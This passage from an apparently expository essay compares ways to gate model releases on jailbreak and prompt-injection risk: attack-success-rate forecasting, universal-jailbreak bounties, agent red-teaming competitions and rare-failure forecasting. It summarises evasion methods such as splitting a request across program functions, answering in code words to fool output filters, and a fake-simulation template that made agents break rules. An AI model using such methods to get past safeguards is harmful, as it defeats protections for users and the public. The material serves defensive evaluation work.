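Running 10,000 attempts at every goal before each release is expensive, especially if the developer has to repeat the test after each fix. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), forecasts ASR@N from a much smaller test.

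The tester first makes $n$ attempts at each goal and records the number of successes. Each goal $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of success on a single attempt, and SABER then models these chances with a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The density near zero behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, so a small $\alpha$ means that many goals have a chance of success close to zero.

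SABER fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ directly to the success counts with a beta-binomial model, which accounts for chance variation in each count. The simpler method is to estimate each $p_i$ as successes divided by attempts and fit the curve to those rates. That would set $p_i$ to exactly zero for a goal with no successes in 100 attempts, even though its true value may be 0.3%.

The third step is to work out how many goals are still standing after $N$ attempts. A goal with success chance $p$ survives them all with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging that over the Beta distribution gives

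$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation holds for large $N$, where the share of goals that no attempt has achieved falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.4$, every tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining goals unachieved.

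The chance that any one goal survives falls exponentially, which is much faster than $N^{-\alpha}$. The whole set falls more slowly because the weak goals go first and the ones left are harder. A higher $\alpha$ therefore means that goals fall faster. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite in one passage, which contradicts their own formulas.)

The factor in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ depends on $\beta$ and is easy to get wrong. SABER's preferred version, the anchored estimator, avoids it by starting from the measured result at $n$ attempts and using only the fitted $\alpha$ to extend the curve:

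$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

Suppose a red team achieves 30% of its goals within 100 attempts each, and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.4. The forecast for 10,000 attempts is

$$1-0.7\times\left(\frac{100}{10{,}000}\right)^{0.4}\approx1-0.7\times0.158\approx89\%$$

Two simpler forecasts are badly wrong on the same data. One uses each goal's observed success rate as its true rate, so the 70% of goals with no successes count as unbreakable and the forecast stays at 30% however long the attacker continues. The other assumes all goals are equally hard and gives nearly 100%.

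The average success rate would give little warning of this. An $\alpha$ of 0.4 with 30% of goals achieved after 100 attempts implies a $\beta$ of about 70, and the mean of that distribution is 0.6%. So this system would pass a gate that limits ASR@1 to 1%, and it would still lose nearly nine goals in ten to somebody willing to spend a few hundred dollars on each. (When $\beta$ is this large, the power law is slightly off at 100 attempts. The correction that Feng and colleagues supply for such cases brings the forecast down to about 86%.)

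An error in $\alpha$ has a moderate effect here, since the forecast is 82% with an $\alpha$ of 0.3 and 93% with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The fit also provides the standard error of $\alpha$, so a developer can put a confidence interval on the forecast and apply the gate to its upper end.

Solving the formula for attempts gives the number an attacker needs to achieve a chosen share of goals. In the worked case, it takes about 230 attempts per goal to achieve half of them and about 73,000 to achieve 95%. Some people may find a limit on this number easier to argue about, because it reflects how much work an attacker must do to get past the safeguards. Feng and colleagues checked three such forecasts for 95% of goals. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

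### How accurate the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench goals, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per goal for each combination, so they knew the true curve. They then used SABER to forecast ASR@1000 from a random 100 attempts per goal.

SABER's forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the forecast that takes each observed rate at face value. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results table.) In smaller tests with about 8,000 attempts in total, SABER's average error was 2.15 points with the attempts spread over all 159 goals and 2.27 with them concentrated on 40. So a developer loses little accuracy by making fewer attempts at each goal, as long as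 it has plenty of goals.

Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate and don't yet know its cause. Underestimating is the wrong way to err for a release gate, so a developer would want to add a margin.

Longer forecasts also depend on how well the Beta distribution fits the data. Nine of the 12 data sets passed a statistical test of fit, and the other three tended to have too many goals bunched near 0% or 100%. The basic model also implies that every goal eventually falls, which would be false of System A in the earlier example, where 90 of the 100 goals never fall. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fraction $\pi$ of goals is unbreakable, so the curve levels off at $1-\pi$. But after 100 failed attempts, a tester can't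 tell whether a goal is unbreakable or falls once in 100,000 tries. The main test extrapolated tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000, while the worked case extrapolates a hundredfold. A forecast that far out is a reason to run more attempts on the goals that matter most, but I wouldn't treat it as a measurement.

SABER also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the forecast, and one whose account the provider closes after 50 attempts will do worse.

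### Attacks that change places

The choice of N affects which attack looks most dangerous, as well as which system looks safest. Feng and colleagues compared the simple variations from Best-of-N jailbreaking with ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained model to write its prompts. They tested both against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as judge. On a single attempt, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate, estimated from fitted curves at about 27%, compared with 15% for the simple variations. The simple variations were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

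The fitted values of $\alpha$ explain the reversal. ADV-LLM has an $\alpha$ of 0.16, which means it works often on some goals and almost never on many others. The simple variations have an $\alpha$ of 0.37, so an attacker who keeps trying can succeed on more goals. A red team that picks its strongest attack from single-attempt results could therefore choose the wrong one for a gate set at 1,000 attempts.

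A very large N has the opposite drawback, because almost everything fails. ASR@1000 was above 87% in 10 of the 12 combinations. A developer who gated at that point would learn that neither model withstands a persistent attacker, which is useful, but would learn little about whether the next version is better.

### The objection that the number measures effort

The standard complaint about ASR@N is that it measures the tester's effort as well as the system, since anyone can raise the figure by making more attempts. If two teams publish success rates without saying how many attempts they made, the difference between the rates may have nothing to do with the systems or the attacks.

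Chouldechova and colleagues put this in terms of the estimand, the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. In a clinical trial, the survival rate among patients in the study is an estimate, and the survival rate in the wider population is the estimand. If more patients were alive after two years on a new drug than after three years on the old treatment, that wouldn't show that the new drug is better. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because the two figures estimate different things. Likewise, the success rate for one attempt and the success rate for the best of 392 attempts have different estimands.

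The comparison of 31% and 89% described earlier, between GCG and a method called Generation Exploitation, has this problem. The original researchers concluded that Generation Exploitation was the more effective attack, but they scored GCG on one response to the last of the 500 prompts it produced for each goal. A fairer test would have used 392 of those prompts and counted a goal as achieved if any of them worked.

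Published attack success rates are often based on very different numbers of attempts. Beyer and colleagues listed the number of attempts behind the headline rates of 13 published attacks. It was 1 for GCG, 90 for PAIR and 10,000 for Best-of-N jailbreaking, but all were reported as "attack success rate".

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much of a typical jailbreak's success comes from the jailbreak itself. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B, mostly counting the best of about 50 tries. The best method scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The plain requests, sent once each as a baseline, scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high, and at least one answer counted as a success for 0.83 of them. They used a different judge, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly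 comparable, but repeating the plain request seems to do about as well as the best method and better than most.

This result supports both sides. It shows that an attacker may need patience more than skill, as the security argument holds, but also that a high ASR@50 may reveal very little about the attack that produced it. The 0.83 probably overstates the danger, because some of the requests were fairly harmless (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps) and a judge's false alarms accumulate over 50 tries just as real successes do. The high randomness setting also matters, because developers with direct access to a model can often choose it but users of ordinary chat apps usually can't.

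### Fixing the threat model and publishing the curve

The reply to the objection is to make the attacker's effort part of the definition. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers write down a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which goals the attacker is likely to have, and the conditions of the attack, including access and resources. The number of attempts belongs in the third part. An attack success rate of 30% is incomplete without these details. Another team could check a fuller claim, such as "an attacker who can't change the model's settings achieves 30% of these goals within 100 attempts per goal."

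Publishing the whole curve goes further, since readers can look up the success rate for the number of attempts they care about. Anthropic's system cards include part of this curve for prompt injection. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 at up to 200 attempts. The Decoder reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

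| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
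| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

A single number per model is not enough, as the Opus 4.6 rows show: the model withstood 200 attempts in one setting but usually failed within 200 in another. Later models have improved further. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Later that month, it reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Opus 5.5's card.

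A low success rate at one number of attempts doesn't determine the rate at higher numbers. If attempts are independent and each scenario has a fixed chance of being broken on each attempt, Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts is consistent with anything from 2% to about 24% after 200. The rate stays at 2% if 2% of the scenarios are very weak and the rest are unbreakable, and it rises to $1-0.98^{200/15}$, or about 24%, if all the scenarios are equally weak. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives a range from 5.5% to 53%. The two ranges overlap, so Opus 5's lower rate at 15 attempts doesn't guarantee a lower rate at 200. Measuring the rate at a second point, such as 100 attempts, would narrow both ranges considerably.

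The Decoder also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the method for clean results, the attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If that's right, a gate that requires zero successes will either block every release or reward weak testing, and a limit on attack success after a stated number of attempts is more realistic.

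The number of attempts to test, N, should depend on how attacks arrive. A person trying to get instructions out of a chatbot makes attempts one at a time and may lose their account. Someone who hides an instruction on a popular web page gets a new attempt every time an agent reads the page, without further effort. Testing 100 attempts might be more than enough in the first case and far too few in the second, so one developer may need different values of N for different products.

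Someone also has to choose N before the results come in. The ranking of systems A and B reverses at the eleventh attempt per goal, so a developer who could choose N afterwards could justify releasing whichever of the two it had built.

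## The case for gating on how many harms an attack unlocks

ASR@N measures how many goals a patient attacker can achieve, but not whether the attacker needed a new trick for each one. This matters most for projects with many steps. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon has to acquire restricted materials, purify them and scale up production, and will have questions at every stage. A single leaked answer helps with only one of those questions, while a method that works on nearly all of them gives the attacker something like an expert adviser for the whole project. On this view, the gate should limit breadth, meaning how much of a harmful domain one attack can unlock.

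In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies contrasts a model that says something toxic once with "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". Davies tests safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why such a recipe matters most to people without scientific training. A novice can't check technical claims, so the answers have to be reliably correct. The novice also needs detailed enough help to carry out most of the steps. Sharma and colleagues therefore define a **universal jailbreak** as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information.

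They illustrate the point with a process of many sequential steps. The best red teamer in their tests got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. In a harsher version, where partial answers are useless and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 20 steps is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. A jailbreak that works 95% of the time raises that chance to $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The exact figures mean little, because real steps aren't independent and an attacker can look some of them up elsewhere, but they show how a modest gain in breadth can make a hopeless project feasible.

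### Breadth across goals and breadth of a method

A coverage count adds up the goals that fell to any method at all. A universality test looks for the single method that achieves the most goals. If $S_{im}$ is 1 when method $m$ achieves goal $i$ and 0 otherwise, the coverage count $C$ and the reach of the best method $U$ are

$$C=\sum_i\max_m S_{im},\qquad U=\max_m\sum_i S_{im}$$

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. $U$ never exceeds $C$, but it can be far smaller. Suppose a red team tries each of ten methods once on each of ten goals, against two hypothetical systems.

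| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| What works | Each method achieves one goal, different from the others' | One method achieves eight goals and the rest achieve none |
| Average success rate | 10% | 8% |
| Coverage count | 10 | 8 |
| Most goals achieved by one method | 1 | 8 |

X looks worse on the average and on coverage. But an attacker has to discover ten methods to unlock all the harms in X, and only one to unlock most of the harms in Y. How much safer this makes X depends on how hard the methods are to discover. If all ten are on a public forum, the difference is small.

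### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic used universality as the standard in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One checks the user's input and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Payment rose with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

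The participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by Sharma and colleagues' estimate, and filed 113 reports. When an answer needed only half the detail to count, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. No report answered more than five when full detail was required.

The coverage count for the same programme was ten out of ten. Four reports broke even the most resistant question at half detail, and more than 30 broke the easiest. The system would have passed a gate that prohibited universal jailbreaks but failed almost any gate on coverage.

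That pass is somewhat suspect because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks everything has no universal jailbreaks, so a breadth gate also needs a limit on false alarms. An all-or-nothing rule also depends heavily on the hardest question, so a developer could pass by including one that almost nobody can unlock, even if attackers easily unlock the other nine. On the other hand, the grading was generous to attackers. In many of the best reports, attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that gained marks for their length.

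Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It performed well on average, cutting the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, also gives the results of a public demonstration that February. Over a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model, spending about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Everyone passed the first question. The first person to pass all eight did so on the sixth day, and four people had passed them all by the end of the seventh.

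Anthropic classed only one of the four methods as universal. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the method for some other questions. The other two people also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. The two kinds of breadth therefore give different counts: four people achieved full coverage, but only one or two did it with a universal method. If a real attacker had needed those eight answers, it would hardly have mattered that some of the four used several techniques to get them.

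If each person's effort counts as one trial, as Kaur recommends for adaptive attacks, the bounty had 183 trials and no universal jailbreak. The 95% upper bound on one participant's chance of finding one is then about 1.6%. In the demonstration, one of 339 participants found one, or 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the systems were different and participants may have shared tips. But at a rate of 0.3%, a thousand similar attackers would find about three universal jailbreaks, and if even one were published, other people could use it.

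### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system after attackers got around it. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model write in riddles or code words, which looked harmless when a filter checked only the answer. The new "exchange" classifier checks the answer together with the question. Later versions run all traffic through a screen that uses little compute and pass only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more.

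The researchers also relaxed the all-or-nothing rule. They counted a finding as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions at half detail, and reported the number of such findings per thousand attempts.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand attempts | Findings that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
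| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

About 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version produced one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours to discover. The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so blanket refusal doesn't explain this result.

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are very small. One finding in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the last generation's rate of 0.019. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The zero for the two-stage version applies only to the bounty. Expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

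A jailbreak can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kinds that beat the old filters. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attack that works on many questions is therefore less useful if every answer is poor, which is a good reason to grade the answers for detail and not just count the questions the model didn't refuse.

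### When every goal falls

Coverage works badly as a gate once attackers can achieve every harm on the list. The clearest case is a competition that Gray Swan and AISI ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. For example, an agent working as a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private, and a shopping agent had to refuse to buy a gun for a 14-year-old.

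Just over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The rate was 12.7% when counted by user session. Yet attackers broke every model in every scenario. A developer who gated on coverage would have learned that all 22 models failed, but not which was safest, and an improved model would probably have scored the same.

A smaller attack budget brought back some of the differences between models. The organisers selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most were close to 100% after ten. Coverage can still rank systems if the tester stops early enough, but it then needs a fixed number of attempts, as ASR@N does.

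Gray Swan's follow-up, the 13-model competition described earlier, set harder conditions for attackers. They had only one planted text and one turn to cause the harmful action and, usually, hide it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Gemini's average success rate was 17 times that of Opus, but attackers succeeded against it in less than three times as many scenarios.

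Opus's count of 13 might well have risen with more testing. It received about 12,000 attempts, compared with 19,600 for Gemini, and successes against every model continued to accumulate at a fairly steady rate.

One participant in the competition also found a broad method, a template that told the model it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. Slight variations on the template produced 63 successful attacks, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. But Dziemian and colleagues counted those 21 scenarios across all the models combined, so the template may have worked in far fewer on any one model. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs the count for that model.

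Gray Swan responds to saturation by continually replacing the scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeat rounds of the competition up to August 2026. New scenarios keep the test difficult, but a developer can't compare coverage across rounds unless it runs the old and new models on the same scenarios.

### The one answer that matters

A universality standard has a different weakness, because a system can meet it and still provide the most dangerous answer on the list. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, raised this objection to Anthropic's bounty when it came out. Willison thought that a partial jailbreak that worked on some of the ten questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

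Whether he is right depends on who the attacker is. The argument for universality assumes a novice who needs help with nearly everything. A trained chemist might be stuck on one step, and a single good answer could help them as much as a universal jailbreak. The argument is weaker still for attacks on agents, because someone who hides an instruction in an email to trigger a bank transfer doesn't need the same trick to leak medical records.

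Governments also care about narrow attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous. It cites the alleged narrow cyber jailbreak that led the US government to act over Claude Fable 5.

Supporters of a breadth gate can reply by weighting each goal by its severity, so that one grave success outweighs many trivial ones. A simpler remedy is to choose a better list of goals. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that malicious actors would need answered, which would at least remove goals that only pad the list.

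Counting by category instead of by goal keeps a long list of minor harms from outweighing a short list of serious ones. But if one success is enough to count a whole category, the score saturates even sooner. Gray Swan's 44 scenarios in 2025 fell into four categories, so four successes could have produced the maximum score. A better rule would count a category only when one method achieves most of the goals in it. Like any universality test, this rule would miss narrow attacks, so any goal too dangerous to be achieved even once would need its own limit.

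### Measuring the effort

A gate that allowed no universal jailbreaks would block nearly every system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found one in every system it had tested. The time its experts needed is more informative. In tests of biological misuse, it rose roughly 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known vulnerability, but had to invent a new attack for the later one.

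AISI found that this progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even on a single model, other kinds of misuse were often much easier to unlock than biological misuse, so a developer that reports a single jailbreak time for the whole model could be reporting the time for its best-defended domain.

Later cybersecurity tests also produced universal jailbreaks within hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes one that AISI developed in six hours, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Penligent, citing the model's system card, reports that AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks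 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

An attacker's effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest domain cost $24. Unlike a saturated coverage count, this measure separates the models by a wide margin.

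The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to reconcile with AISI's quick successes, since a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,000. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. AISI's experts may also have found cheaper attacks than FAR.AI did. The definition of a gate based on effort therefore has to include who searches, their tools, the domain, and the minimum number of hours or dollars.

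Even then, the figure measures the effort of finding a jailbreak, and the next person to use it may need almost none. AISI's 10-minute result shows how little time an attack takes once it is public. How quickly the developer fixes known attacks therefore matters too. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of certain universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums, under the program described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI reproduces reported attacks, adds mitigations and tests again. Developers can't apply such fixes to copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can also switch off the model's external filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals. If such a model has dangerous knowledge, a gate based on the effort to unlock a domain would probably rule out its release.

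## The case for gating on a forecast of failures at deployment scale

A breadth gate limits what one attacker can unlock, but a developer that serves millions of people also has to consider all the queries its users will send. A test covers hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that, because of this difference in scale, a test can miss a serious failure even when its queries are perfectly representative. On this view, the gate should limit the predicted chance of failure at the query volume the developer expects after release.

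*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests, except that about one prompt in every 100 million is likely to get past its refusals. A test of a million prompts would probably miss all such prompts, but about a hundred would turn up among ten billion prompts after release.

To keep the chance of even one failure in a billion queries below 1%, the average chance of failure per query has to be below about one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, confirming that would take some 300 billion queries without a failure. That is too many to run, so the developer has to extrapolate from a smaller test. SABER does this for repeated attempts at a fixed list of goals, and Jones and colleagues do it for new queries.

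### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal in a test, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. The elicitation probability distinguishes them where a pass or fail result doesn't, so a test can provide information about future failures even if no failures occur during the test.

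Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the elicitation probabilities of the $n$ queries that users will send. The three measures are:

- **Worst-query risk**, the highest elicitation probability among them, $\max_i p_i$. It describes the most effective query that anyone will happen to send.
- **Behaviour frequency**, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 50%. It counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
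- **Aggregate risk**, the chance that at least one of the $n$ responses shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is nearly safe. If each query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is 0.0001% and the behaviour frequency is zero at any ordinary threshold. But the aggregate risk is 63% over a million queries and 99.995% over ten million.

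Suppose instead that one query in a million produces the behaviour 90% of the time and the rest never do. The aggregate risk over a million queries is about 59%, almost the same as before, but now the developer can look for the bad query and train the model to refuse it. That remedy isn't available in the first case, because no particular query accounts for the risk.

For $n$ randomly drawn queries, the expected aggregate risk is $1-(1-\bar p)^n$, which depends on the elicitation probabilities only through their mean $\bar p$, the average success rate on deployment traffic. A defender of averages could reply that the forecast only adds an exponent to this mean, but the mean is hard to measure when rare queries supply most of it. In the second case, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the bad query, and the measured average would then be zero.

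A limit on aggregate risk makes sense only for harms where a single failure is serious, which are the harms Jones and colleagues have in mind. Over billions of queries, some user will almost certainly get a rude reply, so the expected number of failures is a better measure for minor harms. The developer also has to choose the number of queries, $n$, for each harm. For a chemical weapon, $n$ is the number of queries seeking help with one, which is far smaller than total traffic and harder to estimate.

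### The Gumbel-tail method

All three measures depend on the most dangerous queries, so the forecast focuses on them. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use it as their forecast of the worst-query risk among $n$ queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of $Q_p(1{,}000)$ but no direct estimate of $Q_p(100{,}000)$.

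They first convert each elicitation probability to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the scores can be any real number, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a valid probability.

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approaches one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding $x$ is

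$$1-e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\quad\text{for large }x$$

The approximation holds because $1-e^{-\epsilon}\approx\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. The chance that the highest of many scores exceeds a very large $x$ is roughly the number of scores times the chance that any one of them does, so single scores must have a tail of the same shape. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, its logarithm is therefore close to a straight line in the tail:

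$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest test scores by ordinary least squares. Schwarzer and Niekum infer from the published graph that Jones and colleagues treat the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores as having a share $i/(m+1)$ of queries above it. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points therefore run from about the top 0.1% to the top 1%.

The last step extends the line. By definition, a share $1/n$ of queries scores above $Q_\psi(n)$, the score that corresponds to $Q_p(n)$. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives

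$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

(Jones and colleagues print $\log n-b$ in the numerator, which doesn't follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign.) Converting back to a probability gives a power law:

$$-\log Q_p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log Q_p$ by the same factor below 1. Suppose that in a test, the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in ten thousand. The values of $-\log Q_p$ are then 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds, and the forecast multiplies $-\log Q_p$ by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

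| Number of queries $n$ | $-\log Q_p(n)$ | Worst-query risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.81 | 45% | forecast |

No query in this test comes close to breaking the model, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to succeed about once in 60 tries. Solving the same line for $n$ gives the behaviour frequency. About one query in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%, and about one in 2.4 billion would succeed more than half the time. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the test data for ordinary queries and the fitted line for rarer ones.

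### Tests on dangerous requests and misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers discarded any query that already contained a key word from the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions.

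In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it. A developer with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate this without sampling any answers, but the calculation misses every other wording of the same information.

The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores and calculates the expected maximum from it, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. Jones and colleagues call the method log-normal because it implies that $-\log p$ has a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

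| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous requests, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous requests, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, makes the forecasts look less useful for a gate than most of them are. Seventy-two percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the share was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

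For a release decision, the direction of a forecast's error matters as much as its size, because a forecast that is too low could lead to the release of an unsafe system. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate the risk in these tests.

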